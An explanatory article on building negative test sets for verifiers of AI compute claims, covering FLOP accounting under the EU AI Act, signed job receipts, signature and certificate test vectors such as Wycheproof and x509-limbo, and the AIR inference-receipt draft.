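# Negative test sets for verifying AI compute usage claims and audit records

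## What is claimed, what is checked and what a negative test is

Compute verification means checking the claims that AI developers and data centre operators make about how much computing went into a model, on which chips and over what period. The party making a claim, called the prover, supports it with signed records. The verifier, which may be a program or an inspecting body, examines the records and returns a verdict. A negative test set is a collection of deliberately faulty records, each with a known correct verdict, used to test whether a verifier rejects the records it should. Much of the method comes from ordinary software testing, but its application to compute records is newer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

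### A claim of 5.76 × 10^24 operations

Take a developer who declares: we trained this model with 5.76 × 10^24 floating-point operations on these 10,000 chips. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and training a neural network consists almost wholly of such sums. Developers need not count them one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, let them multiply four quantities instead:

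C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. For example, 10,000 chips running for 400 hours (1.44 million seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, perform 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. This run also uses 4 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

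*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, contains a real claim of this kind, that the larger model used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 88,000 chip-hours. The FLOP total depends on utilisation as well as chip-hours. The developers took their utilisation figures from measurements on the smaller model. If they had assumed a flat 30 per cent, the same chip-hours would have given less than half as many FLOP.

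Under the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The imaginary run used 58 per cent of the threshold amount, and about 7,400 more chips doing the same work would have pushed it over.

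A regulator could test the figure against a second estimate, which for many language models is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model reads). For a model with 96 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives the same 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report both estimates. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible in itself. A developer who used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 5.76 × 10^24 would therefore pass. The study acknowledges that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, since the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates, and this is why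 there is interest in signed records.

### From the job to the verdict

Suppose the developer split the run into 100 jobs, each using all 10,000 chips for four hours. One job then accounts for 40,000 chip-hours and 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP.

When a job ends, the hardware or the training platform writes a receipt, a signed record of that job alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor, which would issue such receipts. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, the processors can combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z. They must also track where each contribution came from, or the sum will count some work twice. A receipt can carry much more than a total. For a training claim, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes fields that include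 dataset identifiers, code versions, the type of accelerator, start and end times, a checksum of the training log and a fingerprint of the finished model, which ties the claim to one exact file.

The developer also signs a manifest of what should exist, which includes the 100 jobs and might include the serial numbers of the 10,000 chips. The audit packet for the claim consists of the receipts, manifest, utilisation logs, hardware specifications and any supporting files. In a simple design, the verifier checks every signature, matches the receipts against the manifest, tests whether the figures agree with each other, adds up the operations and returns a verdict.

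*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that follows this path but focuses on what went into a model rather than how much compute it took. An engineer submits the model, the dataset and the training parameters, and the platform runs the job and issues a signed record. A verifier uploads the record, and the service validates its format, checks its signature and inspects the attestation file it refers to. The service can also recompute the hashes of the stored files and compare them with the recorded ones.

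How much detail the verifier receives depends partly on convenience. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so the Joint Research Centre study suggests that regulators accept averages over the cluster instead of a log from every chip. This greatly reduces reporting, but the verifier then cannot detect an edit to one chip's log.

### Hashes, signatures and sealed processors

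A hash is a short string, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Anyone who recorded the hash of a training log in March can check in June whether the log has changed.

A digital signature also ties a record to its signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to turn the record's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how an AI chip could sign records of its own workload. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other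 sign of activity. A security module creates the key pair, the public key is published before measuring starts, and the chip signs its readings with the private key.

A signature protects a single record. A hash chain protects a sequence of receipts by including in each one the hash of the receipt before it. If somebody removes receipt 37, the hash in receipt 38 no longer matches the receipt before it. But removing the last few receipts breaks no link, so detecting that requires knowing the chain's length or its last receipt. A Merkle tree similarly protects large collections. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for public logs of website certificates, describes it as a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. The single hash at the top, the Merkle root, therefore depends on every record below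 it. A developer who publishes the root commits to all 100 receipts at once and can later prove that a given receipt belongs to the set by supplying at most seven more hashes.

A prover could also submit a genuine report from last month in place of one from today. To guard against this, the verifier sends the prover a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the signed reply must contain that number.

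A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from such hardware about its own state, typically including hashes of the software it has loaded. The signing key's certificates chain back to the manufacturer. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines three roles. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For a compute claim, the relying party might be a regulator that never examines the evidence itself.

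*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines these pieces to audit a language model's assessment of grant applications. Anyone who holds the evidence can run five checks. The attestation signature must trace back to the hardware maker, and the measurement of the loaded model, rubric and prompt must match the manifest. The output hash must match the output, and the submission hash must match the file the agency holds. A timestamp from a trusted authority must predate any dispute. A compute packet needs much the same checks, with the job's log and the trained model in place of the assessment. It also needs some test of the numbers, because all five checks could succeed on a receipt with a false total.

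O'Gara and colleagues list interference with the meter as a possible attack, and a falsified meter produces a wrong reading with a valid signature. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about training records in general: an adversary who compromises the signing infrastructure, or the training environment it attests to, can produce valid provenance for a poisoned run.

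### One valid record, one change, one expected verdict

A negative case starts from a record that the verifier accepts. The tester makes one change to it and writes down in advance the verdict the verifier should return, along with a reason code, which is a fixed label for the check that should fail. Because the two versions differ only in that change, any difference in verdict must come from it. Software testers call this approach data mutation, which *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) describes as applying a set of operators to an existing test case to generate new ones. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer afterwards, as they would with random test data.

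The receipt for one of the 100 jobs lists 10,000 chips, a start at 08:00, an end at 12:00, 40,000 chip-hours and 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP. A tester can change the chip-hours from 40,000 to 4,000 and leave the signature alone. The signature then no longer matches the record, and the verifier should reject the receipt with a code such as SIGNATURE_INVALID.

Now the tester makes the same edit, signs the altered receipt again with the valid key, and recomputes any hash chain or Merkle root that includes it. Every cryptographic check passes, but the content is still wrong. The receipt states 4,000 chip-hours, while 10,000 chips running for four hours make 40,000, and the chips would have had to run at 400 per cent of their top speed to complete the stated operations in 4,000. A verifier should reject the receipt with a code such as CHIP_HOURS_MISMATCH, but one that checks only signatures will accept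 it. This failure is the more worrying one for compute claims because the party with a motive to shrink the number often holds the key.

A more careful liar would adjust every field, to 1,000 chips, 4,000 chip-hours and 5.76 × 10^21 FLOP. The receipt would then be internally consistent, and only outside evidence, such as the manifest's list of chips or a power log, could expose the lie. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more demanding remedy, in which the prover logs snapshots of the model during training and the verifier replays segments of the run to check them against the log.

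The edit without a new signature breaks both the signature rule and the arithmetic rule, and a verifier that stops at the first failure will report only one of them. If the programmer forgot the arithmetic check, the verifier still rejects the receipt because of its signature, and a tester who looks only for a rejection will wrongly conclude that the verifier catches false chip-hours. If the programmer forgot the signature check instead, the arithmetic check may reject the receipt, and the tester will think the verifier checks signatures. The reason code reveals this second mistake, so a test should count as passed only when both the verdict and the code match the expected ones. A cleaner signature test changes a field that no other rule checks, such as a free-text job label.

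Software testers call it input masking when one invalid input hides a bug in the check on another. *An Experiment to Compare Combinatorial Testing in the Presence of Invalid Values* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) works out the odds of finding such a bug in a customer registration service that checks title, family name and address. The family name check wrongly returns the error code for a bad title. A test with a good title and a bad name reveals the bug, but if the title is also bad, the service returns the title code, as a correct program might, and the bug stays hidden. Nine possible inputs contain the bad name and three of those also contain the bad title, so a tester who picks one of the nine at random finds the bug two times in three. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012) recommends that each test case for invalid input cover exactly one invalid condition.

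One change means one broken rule, even if it alters many bytes. The re-signed receipt differs from the original in its chip-hours, its signature and every dependent hash, but only its content is wrong.

### Tampering, inconsistency and missing evidence

Tampering is altering a record after its signer has closed it. A verifier can detect it by checking hashes and signatures, without knowing anything about computing. An inconsistency is a contradiction between figures, either within one receipt or between a receipt and the manifest, a log or the chip's top speed. The verifier needs rules about the records' content to find an inconsistency, because the contradictory figures may all carry valid signatures.

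Missing evidence is harder to detect, because the remaining records can all be genuine and consistent with each other. If the developer ran 174 jobs instead of 100, its true total would be just above 10^25 FLOP. It could still sign a manifest listing only 100 jobs and submit the 100 matching receipts, with every signature valid and every sum correct. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting, and the Joint Research Centre study distinguishes providers who under-report a training run from providers who never declare it. To check completeness, meaning whether the evidence includes every record that should exist, the verifier needs information from outside the submitted records. Compute accounting, for instance, compares the declared work with the data centre's capacity.

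Certificate logs have a partial solution that could also work here. A log issues a signed timestamp as a promise to include a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof of inclusion. A log that cannot supply the proof has operated incorrectly, according to a late draft of the IETF standard. If chips issued a signed notice at the start of each job, and the verifier received it directly, the verifier could detect a missing receipt in the same way.

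Besides accept and reject, a verifier needs a third verdict, inconclusive, for packets too incomplete to support or refute the claim. The right verdict depends on both the claim and what is missing. If one of the 100 receipts is missing, the packet doesn't support the exact figure of 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier has reason to trust the manifest about the missing job, the packet may well still support the weaker claim that the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, because 10,000 chips at full speed for four hours can perform at most 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP.

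The verifier commits a false acceptance when it passes a faulty record, and a false rejection when it refuses an honest one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a monitor that uses no records. A coil picks up the current that a graphics processor draws, and a statistical model of permitted work flags any current that does not fit. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows with prohibited training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training by alternating it with declared inference, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

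### Why honest records are not enough

Kimpson's monitor also shows how a test on declared work alone can mislead. The monitor learns from a recording of permitted activity. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can then miss later hidden training. It still raises no alarm on declared work, so it would get a perfect score on such a test.

A verifier that accepts every record will pass any test that contains only honest records, however many there are. Such a test measures how often the verifier wrongly refuses a record, but not how often it wrongly accepts one, because the test contains no records that should be refused. There is reason to suspect the code that refuses faulty records. Fögen and Lichter cite earlier work that found the density of faults to be up to three times as high in error-handling procedures as in normal ones. In their own analysis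 of bug reports for life insurance software, 51 of 212 reports described robustness failures, many of them triggered by invalid combinations of values.

A test set containing only faulty records would also be inadequate, because a verifier that rejects everything would pass it. A challenge set therefore mixes negative cases with benign controls, which are unusual but honest records that the verifier should accept. The TMAP software-testing guide *Right paths / Fault paths* calls for both a valid and an invalid situation at every defined check. *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (2018) generates pairs of inputs, one on each side of the boundary, on the grounds that typical test cases reveal little about behaviour near it.

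Compute records are a good source of such controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Under the European Commission guidelines this recomputation need not count, so the declaration can be correct. The same guidelines ask for estimates accurate within 30 per cent, and a programmer could easily turn that margin into a rule that compares declarations with raw meter readings. The rule would catch some operators who lie, but it would also reject this one, and testing it only on faulty records, however many, would not reveal the mistake.

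## Test vectors for signatures and certificates

Checking a compute receipt starts with its signature, and a verifier that accepts forged signatures can't rely on anything else in the packet. Programmers rarely write the signature check themselves and instead call a cryptographic library. Developers have spent ten years building negative tests for these libraries. The tests weren't designed for compute receipts, but they also apply there because a chip or training platform can sign its receipts with the same algorithms that protect websites.

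### Project Wycheproof

A test vector is a fixed input together with the output that a correct program should give. *Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016), announced in December 2016, is a collection of tests based on known attacks. Google's cryptographers surveyed the research literature and turned most of the attacks they found into tests. The first release had over 80 test cases, which had already uncovered more than 40 security bugs. The team could recover the private key in some widely used libraries, and anyone who recovers a prover's private key can sign any receipt in the prover's name.

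C2SP, the community organisation that now maintains Wycheproof, lists 38 groups of algorithms and functions, including ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Wycheproof once included programs that ran the tests against particular libraries. C2SP removed these programs because they found flaws only after developers had committed the faulty code. It now asks developers to run the vectors on every change to their own code. iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, has developers who leave the vectors out of their routine tests because the full set takes too long.

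Each Wycheproof file covers one algorithm with one set of parameters. Tests that share a public key form a group, and each test has a number, a comment, a message, a signature, one or more flags and an expected result. Notes at the top of the file explain each flag, giving the type of bug, the likely effect of failing the test and the identifiers of any similar published vulnerabilities (CVEs).

One such file, in the copy kept by BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, has 474 tests for ECDSA, a common signature scheme. An ECDSA signature consists of two large numbers, r and s, packed into a string of bytes that also states their lengths. Many of the tests start from the same valid signature:

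| Test | Change to the valid signature | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | valid |
| 5 | s replaced by n − s, where n is a constant of the scheme | valid |
| 6 | Required zero byte before s left out | invalid |
| 10 | Stated length 70 bytes instead of 69 | invalid |
| 21 | Whole signature deleted | invalid |
| 23 | Zero bytes appended and the stated length adjusted | invalid |

Test 5 matters for compute records because an ECDSA signature stays valid when s is replaced with n − s, so anyone who holds a signed receipt can make a second valid signature for it without the private key. Suppose a prover loses one of its 100 receipts and replaces it with a copy of another, changing only the signature. A verifier that identifies receipts by hashing the whole file, signature included, will count 100 different receipts. It should compare job numbers instead.

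Wycheproof also has a third label, "acceptable". Trail of Bits' *Wycheproof*, a chapter in the security company's testing handbook, defines it as a case that should ideally fail but may pass. The label means that the tester will tolerate either acceptance or rejection, whereas "inconclusive" is a verdict that the verifier returns. Testers can easily overlook acceptable cases. The handbook's sample program, for example, checks only the valid and invalid cases, so it doesn't show how a library treats the rest. BoringSSL's *Handle "acceptable" Wycheproof inputs unambiguously* sets out a stricter rule. BoringSSL's tests treat an acceptable case as invalid unless the tester has listed its flag as allowed, so someone has to decide whether to allow each kind of deviation.

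The ECDSA file assigns the missing zero byte in test 6 the bug type LEGACY. According to Project Wycheproof's *Wycheproof formats for test vectors*, this type covers slightly wrong formats that libraries often accept for compatibility, and typically neither accepting nor rejecting them is a failure. The expected result for test 6 is still rejection, although the file's notes say that accepting such a signature typically creates no vulnerability.

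The flags resemble reason codes, but only the human reader sees them. A signature library usually returns only yes or no, so a rejection for the wrong reason still counts as a pass. Wycheproof reduces this risk by confining malformed input to individual tests and keeping the data shared within each group, such as the public key, well formed.

### Five bugs in elliptic

Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (November 2025) describes how an intern ran the vectors against elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week. Several tests failed on 9 July 2024. The intern read the code behind each failure to separate real faults from false alarms, and by the next day had confirmed faults in two of the library's signature schemes. The work led to five CVEs, three of them for minor parsing errors that made the library accept badly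 formatted signatures. One of those three was for a missing zero byte like the one in test 6, but before r, a deviation that Wycheproof's notes call typically harmless.

One of the two serious faults was a missing range check in EdDSA, another signature scheme. An EdDSA signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number s. The verifier multiplies a fixed point G by s and compares the result with a value that it computes from R, the public key and the message. Because the multiples of G repeat after n steps, s and s + n give the same result:

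(s + n) · G = s · G

The standard therefore requires 0 ≤ s < n, but elliptic never checked this. Anyone who had seen one valid signature could add n to s and get another that the library accepted. This does not change the signed message, so an attacker could not use it to alter the chip-hours on a receipt. But two inspectors using different libraries could disagree about whether the same audit packet was valid, and Trail of Bits warned that such disagreements can break protocols whose participants must all agree. The maintainers merged a fix on 16 July 2024, the day they received the report.

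The other serious fault caused false rejections. ECDSA signs a hash of the message, and if the hash has more bits than n, the verifier must keep only the leftmost bits. With a 256-bit hash and a 192-bit n, it should drop the last 64. The elliptic library measured the hash's length after converting it to a number, which removed any leading zeros. The test vector used the message 426479724, whose hash begins with four zero bytes. The library therefore measured 224 bits instead of 256, dropped 32 bits instead of 64 and rejected a valid signature. Only about one random hash in 4.3 billion begins with four zero bytes, so a tester has to search for such a message. If an honest prover's receipt had such a hash, signing it again wouldn't help, because the hash depends only on the receipt's content.

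Trail of Bits reported this fault on 17 July 2024 and sent three follow-ups, but received no response. Its 90-day disclosure period ended that October, and the fault was still there when the company published its account 13 months later.

A fixed vector may also test a rule only approximately. For the range check on s, a tester would ideally have one signature with s just below n and another with s equal to n. EdDSA hashes the public key together with the message, which makes such signatures hard to construct, so the BoringSSL developers generated many signatures and picked suitable ones. Their tests are sensitive to the top 32 bits of s, so they could miss a coding error in the lower digits of the limit.

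### Certificate chains and disputed verdicts

To rely on a signature, the verifier also has to know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named subject, such as a website or a device. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and the verifier follows this chain until it reaches a root certificate it already trusts, such as a chip manufacturer's.

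Trail of Bits' *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* explains why certificate chains are hard to verify. Certificates in the common X.509 format can limit the length of the chain, the names it may cover and the purposes of each key. There may also be several possible chains, so if one fails, the verifier must go back and try another. Some configurations of OpenSSL, a widely used library, once accepted chains in which an ordinary certificate was used to sign another, as if it belonged to a certificate authority.

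Trail of Bits created the x509-limbo test set while helping to write a new certificate verifier for Python. Each test supplies the certificates, the trusted roots and, where needed, a date and an expected name. The expected result is either success or failure. The company ran the tests on existing verifiers before writing its own, and found disagreements involving OpenSSL, the Go programming language's verifier and two verifiers written in Rust.

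The Go developers have since added x509-limbo to their own tests. According to Go's *crypto/internal/cryptotest*, they listed the existing disagreements as exceptions so they could catch new errors without first resolving every old one. The list in Go (2026) has 52 entries. In 48 of them, Go accepts a chain that should be rejected according to the test set, and in the other four it rejects a chain that should be accepted. Eight entries are marked as work still to do, and the rest have a stated reason.

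Some of these reasons are practical. The Go developers enforced a limit on the length of serial numbers, but reversed the change because it broke so many private certificate systems. Others concern security. The standard exempts certificates that an authority issues to itself from limits on chain length, but Go counts them because the exemption weakens the limit. In one case, the correct result is unclear. Go rejects a certificate half a second after its stated expiry time, while the test set expects it to be accepted, although according to the test's own description there is "no clear 'winning' interpretation".

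The correct verdict can also depend on which rules apply. The internet standard implicitly permits a certificate authority's own certificate at the end of a chain, where a website's certificate would normally be, but the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, forbid it. The test set has a case for each set of rules. Go accepts such chains, which contradicts the expected result under the industry rules. The Python verifier for which Trail of Bits built x509-limbo rejects them, so Debian's *test_limbo.py*, a copy of that verifier's test code, skips the case based on the internet standard.

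A compute challenge set would face the same problem. For instance, leaving repeated calculations out of a declared FLOP total can be correct under the European Commission's guidelines but wrong under a rule that counts every operation. Each test should name the rule behind its expected verdict, and a verifier's developers should publish their exceptions with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a considered disagreement from a bug.

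Go also reaches one correct verdict for the wrong reason. Three tests use certificates with so many restrictions on names that a slow verifier could become overloaded. Go handles two of them without trouble and accepts them, although the expected result is rejection. It rejects the third, but only because the certificate gives the website's name in an obsolete field, so the test counts as a pass without testing for overload. Go also skips every test that involves a revocation list, which lists certificates withdrawn by their issuers. This would be a serious omission for compute receipts, because a manufacturer that discovers a signing key has been stolen needs a way to make verifiers stop trusting that key.

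### Beyond a fixed list

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several verifiers and looks for disagreements. If one accepts a certificate chain and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong, or the standard is unclear. Nobody has to decide the correct verdict in advance, so the tester can try large numbers of computer-generated inputs. Somebody still has to study each disagreement to decide which verifier is wrong, and a new receipt format may have only one verifier, in which case the method can't be used.

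Randomly altered inputs can also cause input masking, where one fault hides another, since one certificate may contain several faults. An earlier study reported that CyaSSL, a small library for embedded devices, misinterpreted a limit on chain length and so rejected certain valid certificates. Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *SymCerts* (2017), showed that the library ignored that limit. They suspected that it had rejected the earlier study's certificates because of other errors in them.

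Chau and colleagues used symbolic execution, which analyses a program without choosing specific values for its input. Suppose the year on a certificate is an unknown, Y. When the program reaches a test such as "is Y at least 96?", the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for each. Each path through the program ends in acceptance or rejection, and the conditions recorded along it describe the certificates that get that result.

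If a field's symbol appears in none of the conditions, the program never checks that field, and you can find the omission with a simple text search. To find subtler errors, the researchers combined the conditions under which one library accepted a certificate with those under which another rejected it. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then looked for a certificate that met both sets. They ran each certificate it found through the real software to confirm that the libraries disagreed.

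This uncovered 48 deviations from the standard in nine library versions from four families of code. MatrixSSL, for instance, misread two-digit years. Under the standard, 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999, but MatrixSSL followed this only from 96 onwards, so it treated a certificate that had expired in 1995 as valid until 2095. MatrixSSL and wolfSSL also checked the code that states a key's purpose by adding up its bytes and comparing only the total. The code for identifying a web server adds up to 71, so any other code with that total would also pass. A fixed list would catch this flaw only if it included such a code, and a tester who didn't know about the flaw would be unlikely to add one.

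The method has large gaps. To keep the number of paths manageable, the researchers replaced the signature check with a function that always returned success. They also shortened names to one byte and mostly used chains of exactly three certificates. Because they had replaced the signature check, their analysis could not have found elliptic's missing range check, which is the kind of arithmetic error Wycheproof tests for.

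Comparing verifiers with one another doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. *On the Unnecessary Complexity of Names in X.509* (Sun, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) examined how 23 libraries handle names in certificates and found 119 deviations from the standards. None of the libraries carried out the text processing that the standard requires before comparing an issuer's name with the next certificate's subject, so comparing their results would not have exposed the omission. The researchers noticed it because they also wrote tests directly from the standard. They blame the standard more than the programmers, and argue that a rule nobody follows should be simplified. A tester can also look for gaps in a fixed list of tests by deliberately altering a verifier and checking whether any test then fails.

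### Valid signatures on false statements

Many of the ECDSA tests use the arbitrary message 123400. If a tester replaced it with the re-signed receipt that reports false chip-hours, the correct label would be "valid", and a library that passes all 474 tests should accept the signature. A certificate chain would add only the identity of the key's owner.

More signature test vectors would not help catch false usage claims, because a signature algorithm has no rules about chips or hours. AIR, a format for signed receipts of AI inferences, has its own strict signature vectors, but a receipt that passes the checks they test can still contain a false number.

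## A signed receipt for one AI inference: the AIR format

Testing for false content requires a receipt format with rules about what a receipt may contain. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes such a format for a single inference, meaning one request to a trained model and its response. The proposal comes with test vectors that give, for each faulty receipt, the stage at which a verifier should reject it and the error code the verifier should return.

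AIR comes from one company, Cyntrisec, which develops software for running models in trusted execution environments. Tsyrulnikov published version 02 on 5 July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months and is not a standard. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft for a similar format, still cited version 02 in August.

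### What an AIR receipt contains

The program that runs the model writes and signs the receipt inside the trusted execution environment. The receipt has 16 required claims and two optional ones. Some identify the receipt by its issuer, the time the inference finished, a 16-byte identifier and a sequence number. Others identify the model, the request and the response, mostly by hash. The receipt also includes the hash of the hardware's attestation document and a copy of its measurements, which are hashes of the loaded software. Two numbers describe the work, the execution time in milliseconds and the peak memory in megabytes.

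No claim in an AIR receipt gives the number of operations, the type of chip or the number of chips used. The receipt also covers only the main processor's protected environment. Cyntrisec has produced AIR receipts on a machine with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, but Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence that the H100 itself was in its protected mode. The graphics processor does most of the arithmetic for a large language model, so the receipt omits the chip that matters most to a claim about compute usage.

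### Four layers in a fixed order

Verification has four layers, and the verifier must complete each one before it starts the next. Layer 1 checks the outer structure, for instance that the receipt is no longer than 65,536 bytes and names the right signature algorithm, Ed25519 (a form of EdDSA). Layer 2 checks the signature. Layer 3 decodes the claims for the first time and checks that they are present and have the right type and length. Layer 4 applies the verifier's own policies, such as a maximum age.

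The verifier checks the signature before the claims, so a tester who replaces the model hash with zeros must sign the receipt again to reach the rule against zero hashes. Tsyrulnikov publishes the seed of the test key, the byte 2a repeated 32 times, so anyone can produce faulty receipts with valid signatures.

Layer 2 is stricter than the EdDSA standard requires. The verifier must reject a signature whose number s is out of range, which is the check that the elliptic library lacked. It must also test this equation exactly as it stands:

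s · G = R + k · A

Here A is the public key and k is a hash of R, A and the message. Some libraries use a looser test that multiplies both sides by 8. The curve has a few "small-order" points that become zero when multiplied by 8. If the two sides differ by one of these points, the signature passes the looser test and fails the strict one. One AIR vector contains such a signature, and two others use a small-order point as R or as the public key.

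Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, puts the checks in a different order from AIR. The paper is about AI agents that connect to external tool servers, such as an email service, rather than about compute. A server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be, and the agent's host program can refuse the server for any of ten reasons. The host checks whether the signer may approve the stated level before it verifies the signature. If an attacker edits a genuine statement to raise the level beyond what the signer may approve, the host refuses it with "signer not approved for level", whereas an AIR verifier would report a comparable edit as a bad signature. The expected error code therefore depends on the order of checks, so a tester can't reuse it for a verifier that uses a different order.

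The paper counts eleven conformance vectors. Like the altered compute receipts, each differs from one valid original by a single change. To reach the signature check in Metere's design, a tester must alter a field that no earlier check examines, such as the server's version number. In an evaluation that included forgeries written by a language model, the host refused every forged statement at the expected check.

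### The vectors and the rules

The AIR draft reports 19 vectors, of which two are valid and 17 invalid. It names twelve of the invalid ones:

| Layer | Checks in the draft | Fault in the named vectors | Expected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, structure | 7 | Wrong algorithm | BAD_ALG |
| 2, signature | 4 | Wrong key; s out of range; small-order R; small-order public key; only the looser equation holds | SIG_FAILED for all five |
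| 3, claims | 15 | Model hash of all zeros | ZERO_MODEL_HASH |
| | | Measurement of the wrong length | BAD_MEASUREMENT_LENGTH |
| 4, policy | 5 | Wrong nonce | NONCE_MISMATCH |
| | | Unexpected model | MODEL_HASH_MISMATCH |
| | | Unexpected platform | PLATFORM_MISMATCH |
| | | Timestamp too old | TIMESTAMP_STALE |

The shared code in Layer 2 does little harm because, according to Tsyrulnikov, each of the four special signatures fails only one check. A verifier that lacks that check will accept the receipt, and the tester will notice.

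The other five invalid vectors include some for extra bytes at the end and for duplicate claims. Cyntrisec's *EphemeralML*, the front page of the project's repository, points to the folder of vectors but doesn't list them, so a rule without a named vector may still have a test there. But Layer 3 has 15 checks and two named vectors, so even if the other five all belonged to Layer 3 and each tested a different check, eight checks would have no vector.

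Several of those checks also contain more than one rule. The first requires all 16 mandatory claims to be present. A programmer could forget any one of them, so a thorough tester would need 16 receipts, each missing a different claim. Cyntrisec runs more than 500 tests on its own software, and these may well cover such cases, but they don't help a programmer who writes a separate verifier and has only the vectors to test it with. The draft lists two verifiers so far, both by Cyntrisec. The second is a small Python program that checks the structure, the signature and the presence of claims. Judging by that description, it would accept a model hash of all zeros, and the vector for that fault would expose the omission.

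The four layers omit a rule that Tsyrulnikov states elsewhere in the draft. A receipt must state whether the software was running in "production" or "evaluation" mode, and a verifier set up for production must reject evaluation receipts. Layer 3 checks only that the mode is one of the two permitted words, and none of the five policies in Layer 4 mentions it. A programmer who implemented only the four layers would therefore accept an evaluation receipt in production. None of the named vectors tests for this mistake.

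The age policy rejects timestamps that are too old or too far in the future, but only the first case has a named vector. The correct verdict also depends on when the test is run. The draft's main valid example has a timestamp from February 2025, so a verifier with a one-hour age limit and a real clock would reject it. To handle such settings, the vector files include policy overrides for the Layer 4 tests.

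*Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of fuller test coverage, though its subject is not compute but the European Digital Identity Wallet, a system for proving facts about oneself to websites and public offices. Its test generator produces 36 transactions, six valid and 30 invalid, which cover all 17 rules. For each run, the test program records the policy version and a frozen evaluation time, so somebody can repeat the test a year later. The trade-off is that the inputs are ready-made facts, such as whether the issuer's signature is valid, so the tests never run a real signature check. The AIR vectors, by contrast, contain the actual bytes of each receipt.

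Some of the wallet cases test precedence, meaning which reason the verifier gives when several rules fail. AIR would benefit from a similar case, despite the usual advice to make only one change. The test receipt would have a model hash of all zeros and be signed with the wrong key. A correct verifier returns SIG_FAILED. A verifier that returns ZERO_MODEL_HASH has checked the claims before the signature.

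### Replay takes two submissions

The one policy in Layer 4 without a named vector is the rule against replay. A verifier that keeps a list of identifiers it has seen must reject any receipt whose identifier is already on the list. A single vector can't test this, because a replayed receipt can be identical, byte for byte, to a valid one. The right verdict depends on what the verifier has received before, so the test has to be a sequence:

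| Step | Submission | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipt A | accept |
| 2 | Receipt A again | reject as a replay |
| 3 | Receipt A with a different execution time, signed again, same identifier | reject as a replay |
| 4 | Receipt B, with the same request and response as A but its own identifier | accept |
| 5 | Receipt A, after a restart of the verifier | reject as a replay |

Step 4 is a benign control, because people often ask a model the same question twice. Step 5 detects a verifier that keeps its list only in memory and loses it when it restarts.

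A developer who spent 1,000 chip-hours on undeclared training could replay old inference receipts, submitting copies to account for that time as inference that never happened. In AIR, the signature covers the identifier, so making a second valid signature for the same receipt doesn't help. But the software that signs the receipts also chooses the identifiers. A developer who controls that software can sign the same inference twice under different identifiers, and the list won't catch the duplicate.

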